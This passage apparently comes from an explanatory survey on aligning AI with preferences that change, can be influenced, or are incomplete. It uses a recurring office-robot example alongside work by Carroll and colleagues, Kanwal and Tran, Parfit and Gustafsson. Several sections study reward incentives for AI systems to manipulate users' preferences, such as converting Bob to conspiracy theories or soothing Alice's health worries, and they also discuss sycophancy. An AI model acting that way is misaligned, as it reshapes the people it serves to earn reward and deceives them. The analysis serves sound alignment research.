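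**Goals revised in conversation.** Both of these models need a list of possible θs. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. They call this an open-universe assistance game. In their example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

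Exact planning is impossible here, so the paper uses a language model to propose sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. It claims no guarantee that the method finds the best policy. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always picked the right answer when it was among 20 candidates, while asking the model directly succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. But when the model had to produce the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33 per cent of the time, no better than the alternatives. Proposing the right goal therefore seems harder than recognising it. In simulated shopping, housework and programming tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, but it cost somewhat more.

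This work is less clearly about preference change. The shopper who says "no dairy" probably wanted no dairy all along. In the experiments, a language model played the user from a written profile, so the assistant's task was mostly to uncover that profile. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research that people construct many of their preferences while being asked about them. If so, the shopper may have no fixed θ to discover, and it is hard to distinguish discovering a preference from changing one.

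**Drifting norms.** *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a thousand people, each with a personal assistant, in a society whose norms keep changing. People adjust their values towards the norms and their neighbours' values. Each assistant estimates its user's current values with a running average of their past values. If the values move by v per step and the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap at each step, its estimate ends up v/λ behind. Assistants in the model can also pull their users back towards this outdated estimate, so the change in users' values is only partly independent of the AI.

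The same formula applies to the office robot. If θ falls by 0.01 a week and the robot closes a tenth of the gap each week, its estimate is 0.1 too high. It keeps making paperclips until θ reaches about 0.46, by which time she is close to wanting ninety staples. If it closed half the gap each week, the estimate would be only 0.02 too high, but random errors in the weekly observations would add about six times as much variance to it. How fast the robot should update depends on how much of the variation in her choices is noise, which the kidney study could not determine.

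Tomašev and colleagues also assume that people do better the closer their values are to the prevailing norms. They present this as a simplification and acknowledge that resisting a social process can be a moral duty. A designer who took the assumption literally would serve the norms rather than the person.

### Ordered at 0.7, delivered at 0.3

A robot that tracks θ perfectly still needs to know which θ to serve. This question doesn't arise in the online game, because θ stays the same within each round. But suppose a person's θ is 0.7 when she orders a batch and 0.3 when it arrives. Ninety paperclips are worth 63 to her earlier self and 27 to her later self. Ninety staples are worth 27 to her earlier self and 63 to her later self, and the even split is worth 50 to both.

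One answer is that the robot should always serve the person as she is now, but this means serving a different self at each stage. Suppose her tastes change halfway through production. The robot makes paperclips for the first half and staples for the second, and she ends up with 45 of each. Both selves value this at 45, and both would have preferred that the robot choose the even split from the start.

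The off switch does not solve the problem either. If she has to decide at the time she places the order, she permits the paperclips, which her earlier self values at 13 more than the split and her later self at 23 less.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes two strategies for someone who expects she will later want to abandon her plan. She can bind herself, so that she later has to do what looks best today. If she can't, she should choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Shefrin (2025) gives procrastination as a typical case, in which people put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again when tomorrow comes.

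| What happens | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| She binds the robot to paperclips | 63 | 27 |
| She binds it to the even split | 50 | 50 |
| Each self directs half the run | 45 | 45 |

Without a way to bind the robot, she can do no better than the bottom row. Her later self will have it make staples in the second half regardless of what it made in the first, so her earlier self might as well have it start with paperclips. Binding the robot can therefore benefit both selves. But if the earlier self alone decides what to bind it to, she will choose paperclips. Strotz's first strategy gives the earlier self control just because she acts first, which is a poor reason.

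The opposite answer is to serve the later self, who will live with the result. In this example, that means ninety staples. This choice is hard to fault for office supplies, because the earlier self will never use them.

A compromise is to count both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should maximise a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities, using her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is. He treats the selves much as social choice theory treats a group of people. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a Cardiff University blog post on the theory, gives a moral reason to include them all. Future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count because their sacrifices put the present self where she is.

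If the earlier self has weight w and the later self 1 − w, the robot should make paperclips when w is above 23/36 (about 0.64), staples when it is below 13/36 (about 0.36), and the even split in between. Her present beliefs matter when the change is uncertain. If she thinks θ has an even chance of staying at 0.7, and the two selves have equal weight, ninety paperclips have an expected value of 54, so she should order them.

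By this standard, Tomašev and colleagues observe, an assistant that learns only from a person's past preferences gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. But the weights are hard to justify, because comparing her selves raises the same problem of scale as comparing different people. The calculation assumes that one paperclip plus one staple is worth the same to her at both times. If she has come to care less about office supplies, her later self should count for less, but we can't tell that from her choices between batches. She may remember how strongly she once felt, which is more than anyone knows about a stranger, but memory is an unreliable measure.

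### Lost ideals and transformative experiences

An example about office supplies makes the later self's case look stronger than it is. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

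Under a rule that serves the present or the later self, she should consent. Under Strotz's first strategy, she should refuse, since the young man bound himself for exactly this situation. A weighted sum could support either answer. Parfit suggests that a person's identity over time may be a matter of degree, so she may feel that the man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her. That might be a reason to give such a distant self less weight, although people do not usually think that a promise lapses because the person who received it has gone.

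Parfit's discussion of past desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests the opposite. He imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. Now that the desire is gone, few people would say he still has a reason to write poems, even if he wanted to for many years.

The two cases show that the timing of a desire is not enough to decide whether it should still count. The young Russian cared about what happened to the peasants, who still need the land, and he saw his own change of mind as a threat. The poet's desire was mostly about his own life, and he is the one who has to live that life now that the desire is gone. Unlike these two desires, most orders for office supplies, such as paperclips, are conditional on people still having a use for them. A robot would need to know which kind of desire it is serving, but θ records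 only how much she values each item.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty, about what she calls transformative experiences. Some of these change a person's values, and some cannot be imagined properly until one has had them. Becoming a parent may be both kinds. If a woman decides whether to have a child by her present values, she relies on values that she expects to lose. If she decides by her later values, she may find that each choice produces a self who approves of it. Pettigrew discusses this problem in a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values, so her approval is weak evidence that the nudge was legitimate.

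A variant of the paperclip example has the same structure. Suppose her θ is 0.6, and using either item makes her like it more, so that θ becomes 0.7 if she gets paperclips and 0.3 if she gets staples. Her later self will value whichever batch she receives at 63, but her present self prefers paperclips, so the weighted sum picks paperclips as long as her present self has any weight.

This calculation assumes that she knows how her tastes will change. Pettigrew's theory allows her to be unsure, as long as she can assign probabilities to her possible future utilities. What other parents say gives her some evidence. But if she can't imagine what parenthood would be like for her, she probably doesn't have good grounds for any particular set of probabilities.

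## When the robot can change the preferences it serves

A robot that can change θ can raise its reward by giving the person more of what she wants or by making her want things that are easier to provide.

Suppose the person in the paperclip example has θ = 0.5 and the robot makes one batch per round. Its best batch is the even split, worth 50 to her, because ninety of either item are worth only 45. Suppose the robot could also spend a round making nothing and persuading her to value paperclips more, which permanently raises her θ to 1. Ninety paperclips would then be worth 90 to her. Over H rounds, persuading her first yields a total of 90(H − 1), while making the even split every round yields 50H.

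| Rounds | Even splits | Persuade her, then make paperclips | The second plan, judged at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| 3 | 150 | 180 | 90 |
| 10 | 500 | 810 | 405 |

With three or more rounds, the robot gains by persuading her, although this leaves her worse off by her original tastes. In a standard CIRL game, it would gain nothing, because persuasion can't change the θ that determines the reward. The off switch protects her only if she can use it before the persuasive round. After that round, she values a change from an even split to ninety paperclips at 40, so she allows it.

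### A decision process in which θ can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has these parts:

- S, the set of states of the world.
- Θ, the set of reward parameters the person might come to have.
- A, the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next state is s′ and the next parameter θ′ when the system takes action a.
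- R_θ(s, a, s′), one reward function for each θ.

The person's reactions are part of T here, whereas in a CIRL game she is a player. The system is given her reward functions and the way they change, so any remaining difficulty does not come from uncertainty about what she wants.

Any θ in Θ defines a reward for every step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the total reward over H steps, with that θ used at every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The office example is ambiguous because the total reward is highest with even splits in every round under θ = 0.5, but with paperclips in every round under θ = 1.

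Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of sequences of θ relative to inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the person. The definition counts influence that is only a side effect, so a system can have an influence incentive without representing the person's preferences at all.

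Their θ is broader than a preference as defined earlier. It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards cannot separate these. Some of their examples may therefore involve changes in belief.

### Two cases with the same numbers

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

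| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has when it happens. The first conspiracy scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, with 20 against 0. Over three, the conspiracies score higher, with 100 against 30, and the gap grows with each further step. Natural Bob would score those three conspiracies at −300.

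Even if Bob's first score were far below −100 to reflect how much he hated the prospect, he would have to lower it further for every step added to the horizon, and influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply. The two selves could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting.

A second example has the same table. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. When she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, including whenever she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a formula that uses only states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description could distinguish them, but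 doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system used by people in many different situations.

### Why fixing the original preferences is not enough

One option is to judge every step by θ₀, the preferences the person starts with, so that a later change in preferences doesn't alter the scores. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy content and converts him again if he recovers by chance. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because each month he would ask for more conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

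The initial preferences can also give the system a reason to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Living as a poet changes his preferences, and he comes to dislike that life. A system that scores outcomes by his initial preferences still motivates him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though each step of that life scores −10 by his new preferences.

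One could defend the assistant because it did what Derek wanted most, and his ambition did not depend on his enjoying the result. Carroll and colleagues still find it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he has given up, and they show that the loss, measured by his later preferences, can be arbitrarily large.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight ways of choosing which preferences count. In the table, r_t(θ) is the reward of step t under preferences θ, θ_t is the person's preferences at that step, and θ_H is her preferences at the end. Every objective except the last is an expected value to be maximised.

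| Objective | Score | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People judge best in retrospect | Ignores everyone but the last, perhaps manipulated, self |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Later changes cannot raise the score | Lock-in, and cases like Derek's |
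| Natural shifts | Σ r_t(θ), averaged over the θ she would have at step t under inaction | Allows the growth she would have had anyway | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would be under inaction | Rules out influence directly | Often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), for the current step only | The system cannot plan to profit from later preferences | Some influence pays at once, and planning ability is lost |
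| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen θ* | Some preferences are the right ones | Someone must choose θ*, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No single score; an efficient policy that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as inaction | No self loses by the system's existence | Often permits only inaction |

The next table uses the optimal policies that Carroll and colleagues report for Bob and Derek. The last column applies the same formulas to ten rounds of the office example. In that example, inaction means making nothing, θ stays at 0.5 unless the robot persuades her, and the privileged preferences are the original ones.

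| Objective | Bob, initially natural | Derek | Office robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Persuades her, then makes paperclips |
| Final | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | Makes paperclips and persuades her in any one round |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Even splits |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Even splits |
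| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Even splits |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Even splits |
| Privileged | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Even splits |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Even splits, paperclips or a mixture, without persuasion |

Maximising **real-time reward** can overrule a person even when all her selves agree. Suppose her original self values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her influenced self values them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. But the influenced self scores everything higher, so the system influences her at every step except the last. A defender could say that she enjoys life more this way, but only if the two selves' scores share a scale, which was already doubtful for different people and for one person at different times.

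A robot can influence a person's preferences without talking to her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays a cooking game with a person who likes delivering plates of soup and is indifferent to fetching onions. Doing either task makes her like it more. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so someone who loves fetching onions can earn up to two more points per dish than someone who loves delivering plates. The robot therefore blocks the plates until she gives up and starts fetching onions.

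**Final reward.** Under this objective, the office robot can leave persuasion until the end. It makes nine batches of paperclips for someone who would have preferred even splits, then changes her mind in the tenth round, so that she values all nine batches at 90 each. The policy for Derek, which is just as odd, is to encourage him at every step but the last, apparently so that the Derek who judges his years as a poet still admires them.

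**Privileged reward.** If the designer privileges θ = 1 in the office example, the robot makes paperclips from the first round, without influencing the human's preferences or taking them into account. A more appealing candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can reach that state and report what they want, so the designer would have to work it out some other way.

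Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The objective that RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each fragment of text is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading all of it. If each whole reply is a step, ordinary RLHF is myopic. Carroll and colleagues make strong simplifying assumptions to draw these comparisons, including that the state reveals the person's θ and that everyone's preferences change according to the same rules. Without these assumptions, training data mix the judgements of many people in many states of mind, and the resulting objective is closer to privileged reward with a θ* that nobody chose.

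### Long and short horizons

The office robot's decision depended on the number of rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic processes with two possible values of θ, in which one particular action causes the change and nothing reverses it. Let r̄ be the long-run average of real-time reward per step. Suppose that some policy π, once the change has happened, earns more on average than any policy that never causes it:

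r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(policies that avoid the change) > ε, for some ε > 0.

Then, beyond some horizon, every optimal policy for real-time reward causes the change. The reward lost in causing it is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step. In the office example, the averages are 90 and 50. The robot gives up 50 in the first round and gains 40 in each later one, so persuasion yields more total reward once 40(H − 1) exceeds 50. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he changes back when the robot does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to him.

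The theorem concerns undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor γ and no final round, persuasion in the office example is worth 90γ/(1 − γ) and even splits are worth 50/(1 − γ), so persuasion is worth more when γ is above 5/9. A designer could prevent persuasion with a lower γ, but the robot would then neglect everything else that takes time.

Short horizons also cause problems, such as clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans far enough ahead accounts for this loss and chooses ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also let a system discover strategies that take many steps, such as building an addictive habit. Carroll and colleagues construct a process in which influence is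 optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session, and its developers regularly retrain the predictor on what users then watched. Each choice looks myopic. But picking the video with the highest prediction improves the policy, and retraining evaluates the new policy. Repeating these two steps is a standard algorithm for long-horizon planning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the policy that maximises watch time over the session. Real recommenders add filters and variety rules, and their users change, so how close they get to that policy is an empirical question.

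### Better than inaction for every self

The last of the eight objectives allows some influence without choosing whose preferences count. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ judges every step. ParetoUD then requires a policy in this set that no other policy in the set improves on for one θ without making it worse for another.

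Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either choice or leave Taylor stuck. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The criterion therefore lets the system encourage either career but doesn't determine which. It also leaves the office robot free to choose between even splits and paperclips. It rules out persuasion, however, because making paperclips from the first round is better by both values of θ than first wasting a round on persuasion.

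Only inaction passes in Bob's case, because every conspiracy the system shows him leaves natural Bob worse off. Only inaction passes for Diana too, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. Every possible self has a veto, as each colleague with an off switch did. But the colleagues all existed, and some of these selves would exist only if the system created them. Suppose the office robot could also turn its user into someone who resents clutter and values each item at −1. That self would reject any batch, so the robot could make nothing, even if it never intended to change the user that way. This criterion may therefore allow a system to do less as it gains more ways to change people.

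The criterion can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a reward of −1. An assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He always falls one unit short of his target, so he drinks two. Every self rates two units above one, and ParetoUD selects this policy. But the man's reward falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. The anxiety doesn't affect the test because each self has the same amount of it on both sides of the comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. It suggests that agreement among selves about an outcome is not enough, because how each self feels also matters.

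### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on the inaction policy, which isn't always clear. A news feed, for instance, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They argue that designers have more reason to be careful about influence when inaction is hard to define.

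This choice can change which policies ParetoUD allows. In the office example, inaction was worth 0 because the person got nothing without the robot. If she would otherwise buy an even split from a shop, inaction is worth 50 a round. Paperclips are worth only 45 to her original self, so ParetoUD now rules them out and allows only even splits.

A strict comparison with inaction can also rule out ordinary help. Suppose using paperclips makes her like them slightly more, and she would have none without the robot. If the robot makes her any paperclips, it changes how θ develops, so the constrained objective forbids making them, however small the change.

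Preferences that develop without the system are not necessarily better, either. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that they may reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, in which case leaving them alone preserves the harm. They suggest that the right comparison varies, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They say this is because inaction leaves preferences unchanged, but preferences can also change under inaction. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's test because the test compares it with itself.

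### Evidence from deployed systems

The invented examples so far show that an objective can reward influence, but not that deployed systems change people. In one experiment on Facebook, reported by Kanwal and Tran, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and found shifts in the emotions those users expressed in their own posts, although nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. In another, researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US election. Those who left consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

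The second experiment matches the formal definition more closely, because it compares people who have the system with people who do not. But it only approximates inaction, because the participants had used Facebook before and most of their friends presumably still did. It therefore measures the effect of leaving, which may differ from the effect of never having joined.

Neither experiment measured a change in preferences as defined here. Expressed emotion is a mood or a habit of writing, and polarisation mixes values with beliefs about the other side. Kanwal and Tran cite other findings with the same limitation: recommender systems made users' consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and generative AI improved individual results on creative tasks but reduced their variety. People may consume different things because they are shown different things, without any change in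 how they would rank the same options.

For language models, Carroll and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training that rewards answers annotators approve of after reading them would be expected to produce it. Sycophancy is better evidence that this incentive exists than that it changes people, since a flattering answer can win approval without changing what anyone values. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning have discovered harmful long-term strategies. Together, these studies give good evidence that platforms affect how people feel and behave, but weaker evidence that optimisation has led systems to reshape preferences to earn more reward.

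### Governing the change instead of choosing a self

A designer might try to discourage influence by penalizing it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express a person's preferences about how her preferences change, and suggest letting reward functions evaluate those changes too. Suppose the office worker dislikes being talked into things so much that the persuasive round subtracts 400 from the total. Over ten rounds, persuasion then earns 410 and even splits earn 500. But from thirteen rounds on, persuasion earns more again, because the penalty applies only once while the gain grows every round.

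Kanwal and Tran propose limits instead of prices. They argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern how preferences change. In their model, a system maximises its estimate of the person's well-being, but only with policies that meet certain constraints. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They also keep the person's beliefs separate from her preferences, and the system's actions separate from the design of the interface. The five constraints are:

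| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between the person's layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Her final self's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline at each step, and the distances added over time stay within a budget |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average |
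| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

A test of epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though the numbers in their reward tables are identical. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob adds errors to his beliefs, whereas a system can nudge Diana into exercising without making her believe anything untrue. The test can detect this difference because the model includes beliefs, which the reward table leaves out. But someone has to decide what counts as an error, and a system that shows only carefully selected truths might still pass.

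Two of the constraints, inner coherence and reflective endorsement, can favour influencing a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. Because the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it learns to soothe her worries about health instead, and she ends up content with fast food. Alice would have been horrified by this outcome at the start, but it satisfies both constraints because her wants and values no longer conflict and her final self has no complaint.

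The bounded influence constraint is meant to stop this. If the limit in the office example is 0.1 per step, the robot cannot move θ from 0.5 to 1. But the budget adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so even a small lasting change eventually exhausts it. A permanent shift of 0.05 uses up a budget of 1 in twenty rounds, even if the person welcomes the change. The formula also compares only the average preferences under the two policies. If θ is a number, a robot that moves it to 0 or 1 with equal probability leaves the average at 0.5, so the formula measures no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares whole distributions.

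Kanwal and Tran present their formalism as a starting point. They leave others to choose the limits, distances and baseline, and do not claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones. The proposal therefore moves the designer's value judgements from the objective to the constraints, where they may be easier to see and dispute.

### What would make a change legitimate

The simplest test is whether the person approves afterwards. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. But Alice and influenced Bob would both approve, so this test permits both changes. Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Early Alice and natural Bob would object, so this test rules out both changes. Unambiguous desirability is stricter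 still and requires the approval of every self the person could become, including those that the policy would never produce.

The before-and-after test also rules out some changes that many people accept. Diana, when tired, does not want the nudge. Someone with an addiction may refuse treatment but be grateful for it later, and a child cannot endorse in advance the values her education will give her. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health services deliberately shape preferences and see this as part of their job. Their argument for intervening is strongest when the existing preferences come from misinformation or addiction, because the person's refusal is then poor evidence of what she would want otherwise.

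That argument is also easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to change a person can describe her present preferences as distorted. Advance permission offers some protection. Diana could tell the trainer while energised that it may nudge her when she is tired, much as Parfit's young Russian bound his older self. But Bob, once influenced, could also permit more conspiracy content, so permission is only as trustworthy as the process that shaped the person giving it. To judge that process, a designer needs its history, including what the person was told, whether it was true and whether she could have refused. θ omits this history because it records only how she ranks the results.

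## Preferences that leave some options unranked

The robot in a CIRL game can compare any two batches because θ gives every batch a number, but the person it serves may not be able to. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options X and Y, she finds X at least as good as Y or Y at least as good as X. If both are true, she is indifferent between X and Y. If neither is true, the options are incomparable for her and her preferences are incomplete. Johan Gustafsson calls this incomparability a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms of expected utility theory.

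Preferences can be complete even though nobody has ranked every possible pair of options in advance. Gustafsson compares a person to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers when needed without having stored it. In this sense, a person's preferences are complete if she would reach a ranking whenever she compared two options, and incomplete if she compares two options and still reaches none.

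### The small-improvement test

Someone who prefers neither of two options may consider them equally good, or may not rank them at all. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) takes up a common philosophical example, the choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. Suppose a student prefers neither career. If she considered them equally good, a slightly higher salary in law should make her prefer law. If she would rather have law with the higher salary than without it, but still doesn't prefer it to the clarinet, then she didn't consider the two original careers equally good.

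The office worker can fail to rank her options in the same way. Suppose she has no exact exchange rate between paperclips and staples, and every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable to her. She finds one batch at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every weight in that range. The 2016 paper has no such person, but its reward formula gives these values:

| Batch | At θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 |
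|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (51, 51) | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| (0, 90) | 63 | 45 | 27 |

Ninety staples are worth between 27 and 63, depending on the weight, so she cannot rank them against fifty of each. She also cannot rank them against fifty-one of each, even though she prefers fifty-one of each to fifty of each at every weight. Fifty of each and ninety staples are therefore incomparable rather than equally good.

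The test assumes that if two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. Gustafsson describes someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. The assumption fails for her because she is indifferent between one lump and two, and prefers three to one but not to two. An improvement may therefore leave someone undecided because it is too small to notice, as one extra paperclip and staple could well be. A larger improvement is better evidence, and the office worker still cannot rank sixty of each against the staples.

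*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies exactly which rationality conditions such an argument needs to show that preferences are incomplete. The paper concludes that the argument need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably does so only if the preferences are complete. If the student's preferences were complete, for instance, her answers would mean that she was indifferent between the clarinet and each version of law, even though she prefers one version to the other.

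### A set of weights in place of one

The office worker's range of weights is an example of a multi-utility representation. This is a set of utility functions such that one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries have such a representation if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms used in Harsanyi's theorem, apart from completeness. Each lottery must still be at least as good as itself. Because some pairs can now be unranked, independence also means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one neither creates nor removes a ranking. Continuity takes a stronger form, requiring that if the first lottery is at least as good as the second in every pair of a converging sequence, the same is true of the pair at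 the limit.

For some set U of utility functions, it then follows that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

If the preferences are also complete, U reduces to a single function, apart from changes of scale. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In the office example, U has one function for each weight θ from 0.3 to 0.7. The functions for 0.3 and 0.7 alone would represent the same preferences. The reward is linear in θ, so a batch that does at least as well as another at both of these weights also does so at every weight in between.

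Robert Aumann had proved a weaker result in 1962. Under his axioms, a single utility function can preserve every ranking that a person with incomplete preferences has, but it also ranks pairs that she leaves unranked. For the office worker, a weight of 0.5 matches all her preferences but also ranks fifty of each item above ninety staples, a pair she leaves unranked. In one of Aumann's examples, which Gustafsson repeats, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There may be no probability of coffee at which she is indifferent. Likewise, the office worker prefers ninety staples to twenty-seven or fewer of each item, and prefers sixty-three or more of each item to the staples, but has no ranking in between.

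Incomplete preferences can also come from beliefs, since a person may lack information about the options. In *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, a survey of later axioms, Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recognised that people cannot always compare alternatives. The later theories represent such a person by a set of expected utilities, which can combine uncertain probabilities with uncertain tastes. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that dropping completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty yields a convex set of this kind.

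Suppose the office worker's θ is exactly 0.7 in an ordinary month and 0.3 during an audit, and she cannot put any probability on an audit. Her average weight could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so she leaves the same batches unranked as before. The robot could rank these batches by finding out the date of the audit, but if the range comes from her tastes, there is no such fact to find.

The remaining axioms are also open to doubt. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that people violated both completeness and transitivity when choosing under uncertainty. Multi-utility theories drop completeness but keep transitivity, while regret-based theories do the reverse. A theory could coherently drop both, but nobody has yet put one in the standard form and tested it. The multi-utility representation may therefore be wrong to assume that people's preferences are transitive.

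### An interval of weights is not a belief about θ

A robot that is unsure about θ may also start with the range from 0.3 to 0.7. If it considers every value in the range equally likely, the mean is 0.5, so it values the even split at 50 and ninety staples at 45. It therefore prefers the split, but would prefer the staples if the split shrank to forty-four of each, whereas the office worker does not rank the two options in either case.

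Learning the true value of θ before making the batch would also raise the robot's expected reward from 50 to about 54.7, because it would make ninety of one item whenever θ turned out to be below 4/9 or above 5/9. But a person whose tastes really are a range has no true value for the robot to learn. If it still makes her pick a batch and treats the pick as evidence, its belief will narrow around a weight she does not have, much as it did when ten people's answers were pooled.

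In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise reward learning for assuming that preferences are complete. They suggest representing a person's preferences with intervals or vectors instead of single numbers. The mathematical change is modest, but a designer still has to decide what an unranked pair means, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Why a comparison can be hard

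Imagine that the robot asks the office worker to compare ninety staples with twenty-eight of each item, then twenty-nine of each, and so on up to sixty-two. She says every time that she cannot rank them. There are at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What holds between the two batches | What further questions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better for her or they are equally good, but she doesn't know which | Help, if she has a way to find out |
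| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Lead her to draw a line where there was none |
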